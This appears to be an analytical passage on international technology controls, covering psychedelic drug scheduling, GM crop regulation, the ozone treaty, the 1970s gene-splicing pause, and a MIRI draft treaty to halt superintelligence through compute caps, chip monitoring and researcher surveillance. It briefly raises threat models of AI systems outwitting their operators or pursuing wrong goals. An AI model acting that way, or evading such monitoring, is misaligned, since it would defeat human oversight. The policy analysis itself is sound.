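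American medical regulation had also tightened before any ban. *Psychedelic therapy without durable effects* (Passie and van Elk, 2026) describes a 1962 law that required companies to prove that a drug worked before selling it. Psychedelic researchers then had to submit their protocols to federal regulators and justify their methods. These requirements slowed new studies, but they applied to all medicines, and most people would want a similar law today.

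The drugs also did poorly in the better trials. Passie and van Elk review 11 controlled studies from 1965 to 1977, mostly of alcoholism, and find that in most of them the benefits did not last beyond a few weeks. *A Systematic Review of Reporting Practices in Psychedelic Clinical Trials* describes four trials of LSD for alcoholism that the American government funded between 1963 and 1968. In one, patients on LSD did slightly better after two months, but the effect soon faded. In another, LSD seemed worse than the stimulant methylphenidate at producing the intended "therapeutic" experience. Both gave patients little or no psychotherapy, so they did not test the treatment many enthusiasts had in mind. But other trials in Passie and van Elk's review included therapy and had similar results.

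Funding stayed scarce even after research resumed. Passie and van Elk cite a finding that the US National Institutes of Health funded no psychedelic clinical trials between 2006 and 2020. They suggest that likely reasons include worries about risk, a federal law against promoting legalisation, and a preference for other research. Stigma probably contributed too. *The Use of Psychedelics in the Treatment of Medical Conditions* says the strict rules discouraged investigators, but notes that some authors attribute the decline in research to the difficulty of proving that the drugs worked.

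The strongest evidence that control itself does harm comes from the practical obstacles researchers face. In 2013, only three of the several thousand hospitals in the United Kingdom held the licence needed to keep drugs like psilocybin, which took about a year to obtain and cost thousands of pounds. Any hospital could hold heroin, which is more dangerous, because British law recognised a medical use for it. A Canadian group spent more than four years getting permission to import MDMA for one trial, although the health ministry had already approved the trial's design. A British researcher was quoted at least £100,000 for 100 doses of psilocybin, partly because so few manufacturers had the necessary licences.

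Article 7 requires a licence, but it does not require the licensing process to take a year. Governments chose most of these burdens, and some have since reduced them. Since July 2023, for example, Australia has let authorised psychiatrists prescribe psilocybin for some cases of depression and MDMA for post-traumatic stress, without leaving the treaty.

A treaty that exempted small research quantities could still have helped. Article 7 applies to any quantity of a drug and has nothing like the Chemical Weapons Convention's 100-gram exemption for research laboratories. An exemption for drugs would need a much lower limit, since 100 grams of LSD is about a million doses. A few milligrams would be enough for much laboratory work, and no large amounts are known to have leaked from research into recreational use.

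It is harder to say how much useful medicine people lost. For alcoholism, the old trials suggest the loss may have been small. The case for MDMA is stronger. In a small trial published before 2013, about 80 percent of patients with post-traumatic stress improved on the drug, against about 20 percent on a placebo. But in 2024 the American drug regulator declined to approve the treatment and asked for another large trial. Because of the rules, it is taking decades longer to learn whether the treatment works, and that delay is a loss even if the answer is disappointing.

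### How slowly the lists change

Article 2 provides a procedure for reviewing the treaty's lists, though critics sometimes claim that nobody can review them. Any member of the treaty or the World Health Organization (WHO) may propose to move or remove a drug. The WHO assesses the drug, and its view is decisive on medical and scientific questions. The United Nations (UN) Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 governments, then votes, and may also consider economic, social and legal factors. In the Centre for International Law's text, a change needs the votes of two-thirds of all the Commission's members, or 36 votes. Any member of the treaty can then ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the decision, and the Council may reverse it.

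The procedure for cannabis is easier because the 1961 treaty requires only a simple majority. That treaty had placed cannabis, like heroin, on a list of especially harmful drugs with little medical value. The WHO's experts did not fully review cannabis until 2018, and in early 2019 they recommended taking it off this list. The Commission postponed the vote twice. In December 2020, almost sixty years after governments had agreed on the listing, it accepted the recommendation by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. For psilocybin, 27 votes would be nine too few. Cannabis also stayed on the treaty's main list, so members must still limit it to medical and scientific use.

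This comes close to entrenchment, since a minority of governments can keep a drug in Schedule I even if the medical evidence has changed. Adding a drug also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the Commission, so the rule favours the existing lists, and many of the original entries predate modern trials. Bolivia found another way out by leaving the 1961 treaty in 2012 and rejoining a year later with an exception for chewing coca leaves, a traditional practice there. Only 15 countries objected, far fewer than the third of the membership needed to stop it. Uruguay and Canada legalised recreational cannabis and stayed in the treaty, which suggests that a government with enough domestic support has little to fear from the International Narcotics Control Board.

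### The Cartagena Protocol and Europe's halt

Gene-modified crops face a much looser international regime. The Cartagena Protocol, adopted in 2000 and in force since 2003, covers trade in living modified organisms. Before an exporter first ships modified seed for planting, it must notify the importing country and supply a risk assessment. The importing government normally has 270 days to decide, and silence does not count as consent. Under the protocol's version of the precautionary principle, the government may refuse the import even if the science is uncertain. An exporter can ask for a new decision when new evidence appears. Crops shipped as food or animal feed go through a simpler procedure, and countries may set their own rules for research in closed laboratories.

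The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety has more than 170 members but no inspectors, and it does not ban any crop. Its members have made very different choices about gene-modified crops. Brazil, for example, plants more of them than any country except the United States, which is not a member. The protocol can therefore support governments that are cautious about these crops without stopping others from growing them. It may matter most in poorer countries, where officials had few biosafety laws and based new ones on it.

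Europe stopped approving new gene-modified crops before the protocol existed. The European Union approved none between October 1998 and May 2004. Governments withheld their votes, though no law required a halt, and in June 1999 five of them (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) announced that they would block approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel ruled in 2006 that Europe had caused undue delay but did not decide whether the crops were safe.

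Research fell along with approvals. Applications for field trials in the EU dropped by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2001, and in 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States. Public opinion played a large part. Supermarkets were removing modified ingredients from their own products, so companies had little reason to develop crops that shops would not stock. European farmers still grow only one gene-modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, and more than half the member states have opted out of growing it.

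The halt had as much democratic support as most European policies, but it also did some harm abroad. Buchanan and Keohane pointed out this weakness of consent by democracies. In 2002 Zambia refused gene-modified maize as food aid during a severe food shortage. Its government cited health fears, and officials also worried about losing farm exports to Europe.

### What the delay of Golden Rice cost

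Golden Rice is the best-known example of a crop that might have saved lives. Its added genes make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. The Swiss-based biologist Ingo Potrykus and his German colleague Peter Beyer published the first version in 2000. The Philippines did not permit cultivation until 2021, and in April 2024 an appeals court there revoked the permit, citing a lack of scientific certainty about the rice's safety.

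In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over the previous decade because of the delay. If each child who dies loses 60 years of life, that is roughly 23,000 deaths, or 2,300 a year. An earlier study by Alexander Stein and colleagues estimated that the rice could save between about 5,500 and 40,000 lives a year in India, depending on how many people ate it and how well their bodies used the beta-carotene. Potrykus has blamed regulation for the deaths and blindness of thousands of children.

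Critics doubt that there was a usable crop to delay. Wesseler and Zilberman treat Golden Rice as available from 2000, but the first version contained very little beta-carotene. A version with up to 23 times as much appeared in 2005. One of the improved lines yielded less than ordinary rice in Philippine field tests, and researchers had to switch to another. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and his colleague Dominic Glover argue that such breeding problems, rather than activists or regulators, explain most of the delay before the mid-2010s. Other remedies also reduced the need for the crop. The share of young Filipino children short of vitamin A fell from about 40 percent in 2003 to about 15 percent in 2008, while the government was handing out capsules and promoting fortified food. It rose again afterwards.

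Supporters can answer that regulation caused some of the breeding problems. Each new insertion of genes needs its own safety file, so developers had a strong reason to choose one line early instead of testing many in the field. When that line failed, they lost years. This is plausible, but it makes the regulators' share of the delay very hard to calculate. The losses since 2021 are easier to attribute, because by then a developer had a finished crop that Philippine regulators had approved, and a court then stopped it.

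The danger from gene-modified crops seems small. The US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the research in 2016 and found no sound evidence that the gene-modified foods on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Regulators could not have been as sure in 1998, when the crops were new, so a short halt was easier to defend then than a long one. Even the lower estimates for Golden Rice would outweigh a danger that researchers have not found in two decades.

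### Europe's new rules for gene-edited plants

Gene editing usually changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen point and need not leave a foreign gene behind. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that edited plants nevertheless fall under the EU's 2001 law on genetically modified organisms. A wheat plant with one small edit therefore needed the same costly approval as one with a bacterial gene, while breeders could still use radiation and chemicals to cause thousands of random mutations without approval.

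The European Commission proposed to change this in July 2023, and negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed terms in December 2025. The terms exempt edited plants that conventional breeding could also have produced from most of the old rules, once a national authority has checked that they qualify. Their seed must carry a label, but food made from them need not. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or to produce insecticide do not qualify, and organic farmers may not use edited plants at all.

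This is the kind of narrower rule sought in the test for stagnation, since it concentrates checks on the less familiar changes. It has also been slow to arrive. Researchers first described the main editing method, CRISPR, in 2012, and the new rules apply only two years after they enter into force, so Europe will have spent at least fifteen years regulating the simplest edits as if they added foreign genes. The change does not help Golden Rice, because one of its added genes comes from a bacterium.

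## The ozone treaty and the gene-splicing moratorium: rules that were revised

The lists of forbidden drugs have hardly changed in fifty years, but other controls have changed quickly. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts gases that thin the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light. Within three years, its members had replaced the main target with a much stricter one. In the 1970s, biologists halted some gene-splicing experiments, then resumed them under strict guidelines, most of which were relaxed within about seven years. The biologists' halt was voluntary and the guidelines were national, so only the ozone treaty is international control in the sense used here.

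### How members change the ozone rules

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had been used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays since the 1930s. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy ozone, and in 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning sharply each spring. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) gives the lowest reading as 194 Dobson units (the standard measure of ozone overhead) for 1979 and 124 for 1985.

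Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, rich countries had to halve their use of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries had ten more years. Members could cancel the last step of the cuts by a two-thirds vote if the countries in favour also accounted for two-thirds of consumption. This rule allowed for the possibility that the science was wrong.

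For gases already on the treaty's lists, members can change the limits and dates through an "adjustment", which no parliament has to ratify. Someone must propose it at least six months before a meeting, and members must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough. This majority originally had to represent half of all consumption, which favoured rich countries. An amendment published by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, replaced this condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* explains that the adjustment then binds every member, usually six months after formal notice.

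Members first used the procedure in London on 29 June 1990 to turn the 50 percent cut into a complete phase-out by 2000. The change took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). In 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Some adjustments are small. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaces "three point one" with "two point eight", which lowered the ceiling on HCFCs, a milder group of substitutes for CFCs.

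Adding a new gas takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The London meeting also agreed an amendment covering more gases, which took over two years to enter into force, compared with about eight months for the adjustment.

Adjustments raise a problem of consent. A parliament that had approved a 50 percent cut found its country committed to a total phase-out without another vote. In Buchanan and Keohane's terms, the members had agreed to the procedure and so had a reason to accept results they disliked. A government that objects strongly may also leave on a year's notice. But national courts may not treat agreement to the procedure as enough. In 2006 an American appeals court ruled that members' later decisions on exemptions were not law that US courts could enforce, partly because enforcing them might let an international body legislate for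 the United States.

### Experts and exemptions

Three panels advise the members on ozone science, the effects of ozone loss, and technology and costs. They must report at least every four years. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), from NOAA, the American agency for weather and the oceans, describes the latest scientific report as the work of hundreds of experts. A list published by NOAA shows that the report's authors include a specialist from the American air-conditioning industry's trade association who also sits on the technology panel. Industry experts know which substitutes work, but their employers may profit from their advice. The panels only advise, and governments make the decisions.

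A government can ask to keep using a banned gas if the use is necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and no feasible alternative exists. Asthma inhalers containing CFCs were the main example. A general exemption, which the psychedelics treaty lacks, also lets laboratories use small amounts for analysis.

Exemptions can become a loophole. Strawberry and tomato growers in the United States wanted to keep using the fumigant methyl bromide, and for 2005 the country obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption. But growers had to justify their needs again each year, and the exemptions shrank until they ended after 2016.

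Ending an exemption can also do harm. American regulators withdrew CFC inhalers at the end of 2008, when most of the alternatives were under patent. The average amount privately insured patients paid for a common asthma inhaler rose from about $14 in 2004 to $25 in 2008. Inhalers used a tiny share of the world's CFCs, so allowing them for a few more years would have done the ozone layer very little harm. The treaty permitted such an extension, but the United States chose not to use it.

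### Why every country joined

Members may not trade the controlled gases with a country outside the treaty unless that country can show that it keeps the same limits. This made staying out expensive, particularly for countries that imported CFCs or the equipment that used them, so some consent was not entirely free. But since countries that kept the limits were exempt, the penalty was for using the gases rather than for refusing to sign.

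China and India, which expected their demand for refrigerators to grow quickly, held out for money. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after the London meeting had created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. Seven developing and seven other countries govern it, and neither group can outvote the other. The treaty now has universal membership, which is rare, as WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* notes. (WMO is the World Meteorological Organization, a United Nations agency.)

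Money is becoming harder to raise. In November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, only $360 million of it in new contributions, according to the Ozone Secretariat. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) puts the previous three-year total at a record $965 million. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026) gives the technology panel's estimate of the need as $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, so the agreed sum covers roughly half.

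### What the phase-out achieved and what it cost

The Ozone Secretariat says countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The atmosphere responds much more slowly because the main CFCs last 50 to 100 years. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Says Ozone Layer Slowly Healing, Hole to Mend by 2066*, ozone-destroying chlorine had fallen 11.5 percent from its 1993 peak by the 2022 scientific assessment, and bromine, which does more damage per atom, had fallen 14.5 percent from its 1999 peak.

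That assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that researchers now expect the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole's ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, over a quarter below the 1990–2010 average, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. It also quotes a NASA scientist who estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. This estimate is better evidence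 for the treaty than either year's ranking.

The phase-out also cost less than many people had predicted. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that halving CFC use would cost about $3.55 for each kilogram avoided. By 1993 its estimate for a complete phase-out was about a third lower. Carmakers warned that new air conditioners would add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a car, but a later estimate put the increase at $40 to $400. Some electronics firms found that they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning.

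Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), one group of substitutes, do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 members therefore agreed to the Kigali Amendment, which aims to cut HFC use by about 80 percent by 2047. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, and that gases that warm the climate less are being developed faster. The refrigeration industry has changed its main chemicals repeatedly under the treaty, so it is hard to argue that the treaty has made the industry stagnate.

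### Catching cheats by sampling the air

Every country should have stopped making CFC-11, a gas used to blow insulating foam, by 2010. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. A year later, researchers using stations in South Korea and Japan traced 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. Several Chinese foam makers had meanwhile admitted to investigators from a campaign group that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. China inspected factories and closed illegal ones, and emissions fell sharply in 2019.

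The international monitors measured only air, so they needed no access to China or to anybody's messages. Their instruments could identify a region but not a factory, and the treaty left it to the Chinese authorities to find the culprits on the ground. This kind of verification requires very little intrusion. It works for a gas made in secret, which eventually leaks into air that other countries can sample, but it would not detect a missile hidden in a shed.

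The method also could not locate the rest of the increase, because few stations existed elsewhere. Foam made with the illegal gas will keep leaking for decades, and Montzka said that a large enough quantity could delay recovery by a few more years, according to South Sudan News Agency's *Scientists said the recovery of the ozone layer is back on track*. At the November 2026 meeting, members could not agree on arrangements for new stations or measures against illegal trade.

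A legal exemption may have done more damage than the illegal production. The treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting gases that factories use up in making other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that governments assumed only 0.5 percent of these gases would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) puts the actual rate at about 3.6 percent and the growth in this use since 2000 at 163 percent. Together these figures imply emissions about nineteen times what the old assumption would have predicted from the level of use in 2000. This will probably delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years.

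Members could tighten the exemption, but they have responded cautiously to a similar problem. Measurements show more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas and industrial by-product, than countries report. In November 2026 members asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged governments to share data voluntarily. The treaty has a fast procedure for changing the rules, but governments must be willing to use it.

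### The halt on gene splicing

In 1971 the American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues worried that escaped bacteria might spread cancer. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses. The group could not enforce the request, but scientists seem to have respected it.

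About 150 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, with more secure laboratories for experiments that seemed more dangerous. For riskier work, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biology, made similar rules a condition of its grants. Britain and other countries wrote their own.

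New evidence soon made the danger look smaller. Specialists in infectious disease concluded in 1977 that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. The same year, biologists discovered that animal genes usually contain interruptions that bacteria cannot process, so a stray animal gene would probably do nothing in a bacterium. NIH scientists also tested the original worry directly by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria in a high-security laboratory and giving the bacteria to mice. The mice hardly ever became infected.

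The NIH relaxed its guidelines from January 1979 and again several times over the next few years, until most experiments were exempt. In 1982, eight years after Berg's letter, American regulators approved human insulin made by gene-spliced bacteria. The rules did slow some researchers down. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert had to take its insulin experiment to a military laboratory in England because the work required the highest level of containment. Its rivals at Genentech used synthetic DNA, which faced lighter rules, and made human insulin first.

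### Scientists as judges in their own case

The people who met at Asilomar wanted to continue the research they were judging. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. The organisers had invited journalists and a few lawyers, but no one represented laboratory technicians or people who lived near the laboratories. The organisers also left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Soviet biologists attended the meeting while their government was building a secret weapons programme it later denied.

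The critics were right about the procedure, though the scientists do not seem to have decided recklessly. Their first rules were stricter than the danger turned out to require, and nobody is known to have fallen ill from an escaped gene-spliced organism in those years. That outcome does not give such a group the right to decide for others, because the neighbours would have shared any real risk without having a say.

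In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and asked a board of residents, none of them specialists in the field, to study it. After several months of hearings, the board recommended letting the research go ahead with some precautions beyond the NIH's. The council agreed in February 1977. The delay was short, and the laboratories gained an approval they could not have given themselves. The NIH later added more members from outside science to its advisory committee.

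### What made revision possible

Revision depended on features of the two technologies as well as on good procedures.

| | Ozone treaty | Gene-splicing guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Safer alternative | Other refrigerants, solvents and propellants | Weakened bacteria |
| Evidence of danger | Direct measurements of ozone and CFCs | Tests in secure laboratories |
| Who had to comply | A small number of chemical firms | Many laboratories, mostly dependent on public grants |
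| Who reviewed the evidence | International panels, including industry experts | A scientific committee, later with more outsiders |
| Direction of change | Mostly stricter | Mostly looser |

Substitutes may be the hardest of these to find for a more dangerous technology. People who bought refrigerators did not care which gas cooled their food, and DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, could expect to sell the replacements. But if the ability that makes a technology useful also makes it dangerous, as with a method for making viruses more infectious or an AI system that can outwit its operators, a substitute that does the same job may be just as dangerous.

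Measurement could also fail if a technology does no visible harm until it causes a catastrophe. The ozone layer thinned over years, which gave governments time to respond, and the NIH could use mice to test the risks it feared. Without a similar series of readings, small, contained tests would be the best evidence, but they help only if the small version behaves like the large one. Outside experts also cannot review the results if firms or armies keep them secret.

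A rule is easier to enforce when there are few producers, and their number can grow as equipment gets cheaper. But the number of producers matters less for revising a rule than for enforcing it. Many laboratories did gene splicing, yet the NIH could relax its rules without asking them all to agree.

These cases are better evidence that an international rule can be tightened than that it can be loosened. Members of the ozone treaty have mostly used adjustments to make limits stricter, with support from firms that sold substitutes. A national funder loosened the gene-splicing rules, and it needed no treaty vote to do so. If members of a large international regime later judged the danger overstated, they would need a way to loosen its rules, and a restriction that most governments had got used to might have few organised opponents. An expiry date would force members to reconsider, but it would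 also let a minority end a rule that was still needed by refusing to renew it. The drafters of any agreement to halt advanced AI would have to choose between that risk and the risk of keeping a rule that was no longer needed.

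## A proposed agreement to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is the most detailed draft of an agreement to halt advanced AI. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies catastrophic risks from AI, published it in November 2025 and later revised it. They want to stop everyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely. They think this could take decades, and the draft has no expiry date.

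Developers make modern AI systems through training, an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well. Engineers can't reliably tell from those numbers what the system will do in a new situation. Scher and colleagues doubt that researchers will solve this problem before somebody builds a superintelligence, and they think one with the wrong goals would plausibly kill everybody. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction, which is roughly what many experts estimate, would justify a halt, because regulators accept only far smaller risks from nuclear power. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk partly by testing its components, whereas the 10 percent summarises opinions about something that doesn't exist yet. This makes the comparison loose, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero.

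### The ban and its thresholds

Under Article I, no member may develop superintelligence or let anyone on its territory do so. Because nobody knows how close to superintelligence it is safe to get, members must also prevent work that materially advances towards it. They must help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to stop such work in countries outside the agreement.

Inspectors couldn't apply this rule directly, since nobody can confidently predict what a system will be able to do before training it. Article IV therefore limits the computation used in training, which inspectors can count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

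- Up to 10²² FLOP, anybody may train a model without telling the authorities.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must report the run in advance, disclose the code, give supervised access to the training data, and use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- Further training of a finished model, including any model older than the agreement, is illegal above 10²³ FLOP.

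DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times as much computation to train as the ceiling allows, and Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at twenty times the ceiling. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because developers get more out of the same computation every year, and because too high a limit could be fatal. They describe their numbers as guesses. The agreement's technical body could make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving cars, medical technology and other work that it considers safe.

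### Gathering the chips

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

Within 120 days, members would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (an AI chip from the American firm Nvidia) in a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic speed, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of a small hidden cluster could therefore easily break the reporting rule but would struggle to break the ban. Large data centres could stay in place under their present owners, while smaller owners might have to move their chips to a shared site and use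 them over the internet. According to MIRI's *Summary*, 16 H100s is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory, so the rule would affect some academics.

Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Members could not normally sell AI chips to non-members, and the agreement's council could cap production. At each site, inspectors would use cameras and measurements of power and network traffic to check that the chips were running permitted models and not training forbidden ones. If they could not confirm this, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The draft allows less intrusive checks at military and intelligence sites, which makes the agreement easier for governments to accept but leaves the weakest checks where a secret project would be most likely.

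### Limits on research and researchers

Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring chips would not be enough for long, because better methods keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires. Eventually the authorities would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They would rather monitor thousands of specialists than everyone. This is a serious argument for the most intrusive part of their draft, but it works only if the monitoring stops with the specialists.

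Article VIII restricts research into training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research into better AI chips and into ways of training models on scattered computers outside the monitored sites. An office of the technical body would classify this research as either controlled or prohibited, and controlled research could continue under monitoring. Nobody in a member country could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

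Researchers often can't tell beforehand whether a discovery will be useful beyond their own field. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, first appeared in a 2017 paper about machine translation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about seven. Under the agreement, a translation team that made a similar discovery would have to report it through a secure channel and not publish it. The same difficulty arises in safety research, where researchers helped develop a way of training models on people's ratings of their answers that also made chatbots much more useful. A student could legally train a small model without permission and then commit an offence by publishing her method, if the office had classed it as prohibited.

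The limits on chip research would hold back chips that do the same work with less electricity, because a data centre that uses less power is easier to hide.

Article IX extends the restrictions to people. Each member would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalised violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, monitor their employment, and place auditors in selected organisations. In a post about countries that refuse to join, MIRI adds that people who do dangerous AI research should risk arrest even if they move abroad to do it, and that governments should discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to rogue states.

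This is surveillance under the definition used here, because it follows private persons from job to job. The number of people monitored would depend on whom the authorities included. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. The most relevant hardware companies have around a million employees, and Scher and colleagues would consider extending the monitoring to chip designers and engineers if governments were willing to pay for it.

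They offer the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, as a precedent. But scientists applied to that centre for money, while researchers could not opt out of monitoring under Article IX. The precedent gives much better support to another proposal in MIRI's post, paid positions in safer research for former AI developers. Another precedent is the American law of 1946 that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule was constitutional. Nuclear secrecy also began inside a government project, whereas much of the knowledge behind modern AI is already public.

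### Two governments in charge

The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China. Both would have to agree to any new measure, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. They would also appoint that body's director and could dismiss them. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without these two countries and that a larger council would respond more slowly. The Council could admit others, but according to MIRI's summary, the two might remain its only members. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

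The United States and China would accept the same ban as every other country, unlike the five nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they would have the privilege of running the agreement. If France joined, a French laboratory would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, to train a medium-sized model. The technical body would pass on everything it learned about the laboratory to the American and Chinese governments, since the draft forbids it to withhold anything from them. UNMOVIC, by contrast, had a one-way rule on intelligence, under which governments could give it information but were to receive none in return.

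Challenge inspections would also need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the accused state has no vote. The United States and China would still have their own spies and satellites, which might reassure each of them about the other, but most other members would have to rely on what those two countries told them.

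*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has very similar bans, shows that this concentration of power was a choice. It is undated but probably older, and appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI.

| | Scher and colleagues' agreement | Draft on the book's website |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The United States and China | 15 states: the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected ones |
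| Challenge inspection | Both must approve | A majority must approve |
| Medium-sized training runs | American and Chinese inspectors must approve in writing | The agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless it asks for more time |
| Reports on those runs | Go to the United States and China | Stay with the agency unless it finds a violation |
| Amendments | The United States and China decide | Any member can block one |
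| Monitoring of researchers | Employment | Employment and whereabouts |

The draft on the website would share power more widely and protect laboratories' information better. However, it would place researchers under closer surveillance, and its amendment rule could let a single government keep the main ban in place forever.

### Sanctions, attacks and withdrawal

If a member broke the rules, the Council could impose extra monitoring, require it to give up hardware or call for sanctions. Article XII goes much further, allowing any member, acting alone, to take "Protective Actions" against a country or group inside or outside the agreement if there was credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. They would have to be necessary, proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort.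 The attacker would have to explain its actions publicly and stop when the threat ended, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

Article II makes this power broader than it first appears, because it defines any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A country that secretly trained a model with half the computation used to train GPT-4 would therefore meet the first condition for being attacked, although the test of necessity should protect it if the model was plainly harmless.

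The United Nations Charter permits self-defence against an armed attack, and many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen. A training run is hard to fit into either category, and a treaty can't take away the rights of states that never joined it. Scher and colleagues prefer to be explicit because a clear threat deters better and written limits may restrain the attacker. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that saving the human race would justify limited military action or even war. Few people who were sure that the danger was real would dispute this, but the target of a strike would presumably be a government that was not sure, and nobody could settle the question beforehand.

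Buchanan and Keohane would allow preventive force only if the attacker was held accountable both before and after the attack. Article XII requires no prior approval. The Council would review each attack afterwards, but since it acts by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

Both MIRI's draft and the book's website cite the American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. But after those strikes, inspectors could no longer account for Iran's enriched uranium. An attack on a data centre could likewise end inspection of any chips that survived.

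A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or destroy its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making machines. Other countries could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence. This would close the loophole that North Korea used when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would also make leaving ruinous for most countries, since their businesses and public services would depend on those chips. Nobody could force the United States or China to comply, so the clause would mainly keep weaker members from leaving.

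### Who decides that AI has become safe

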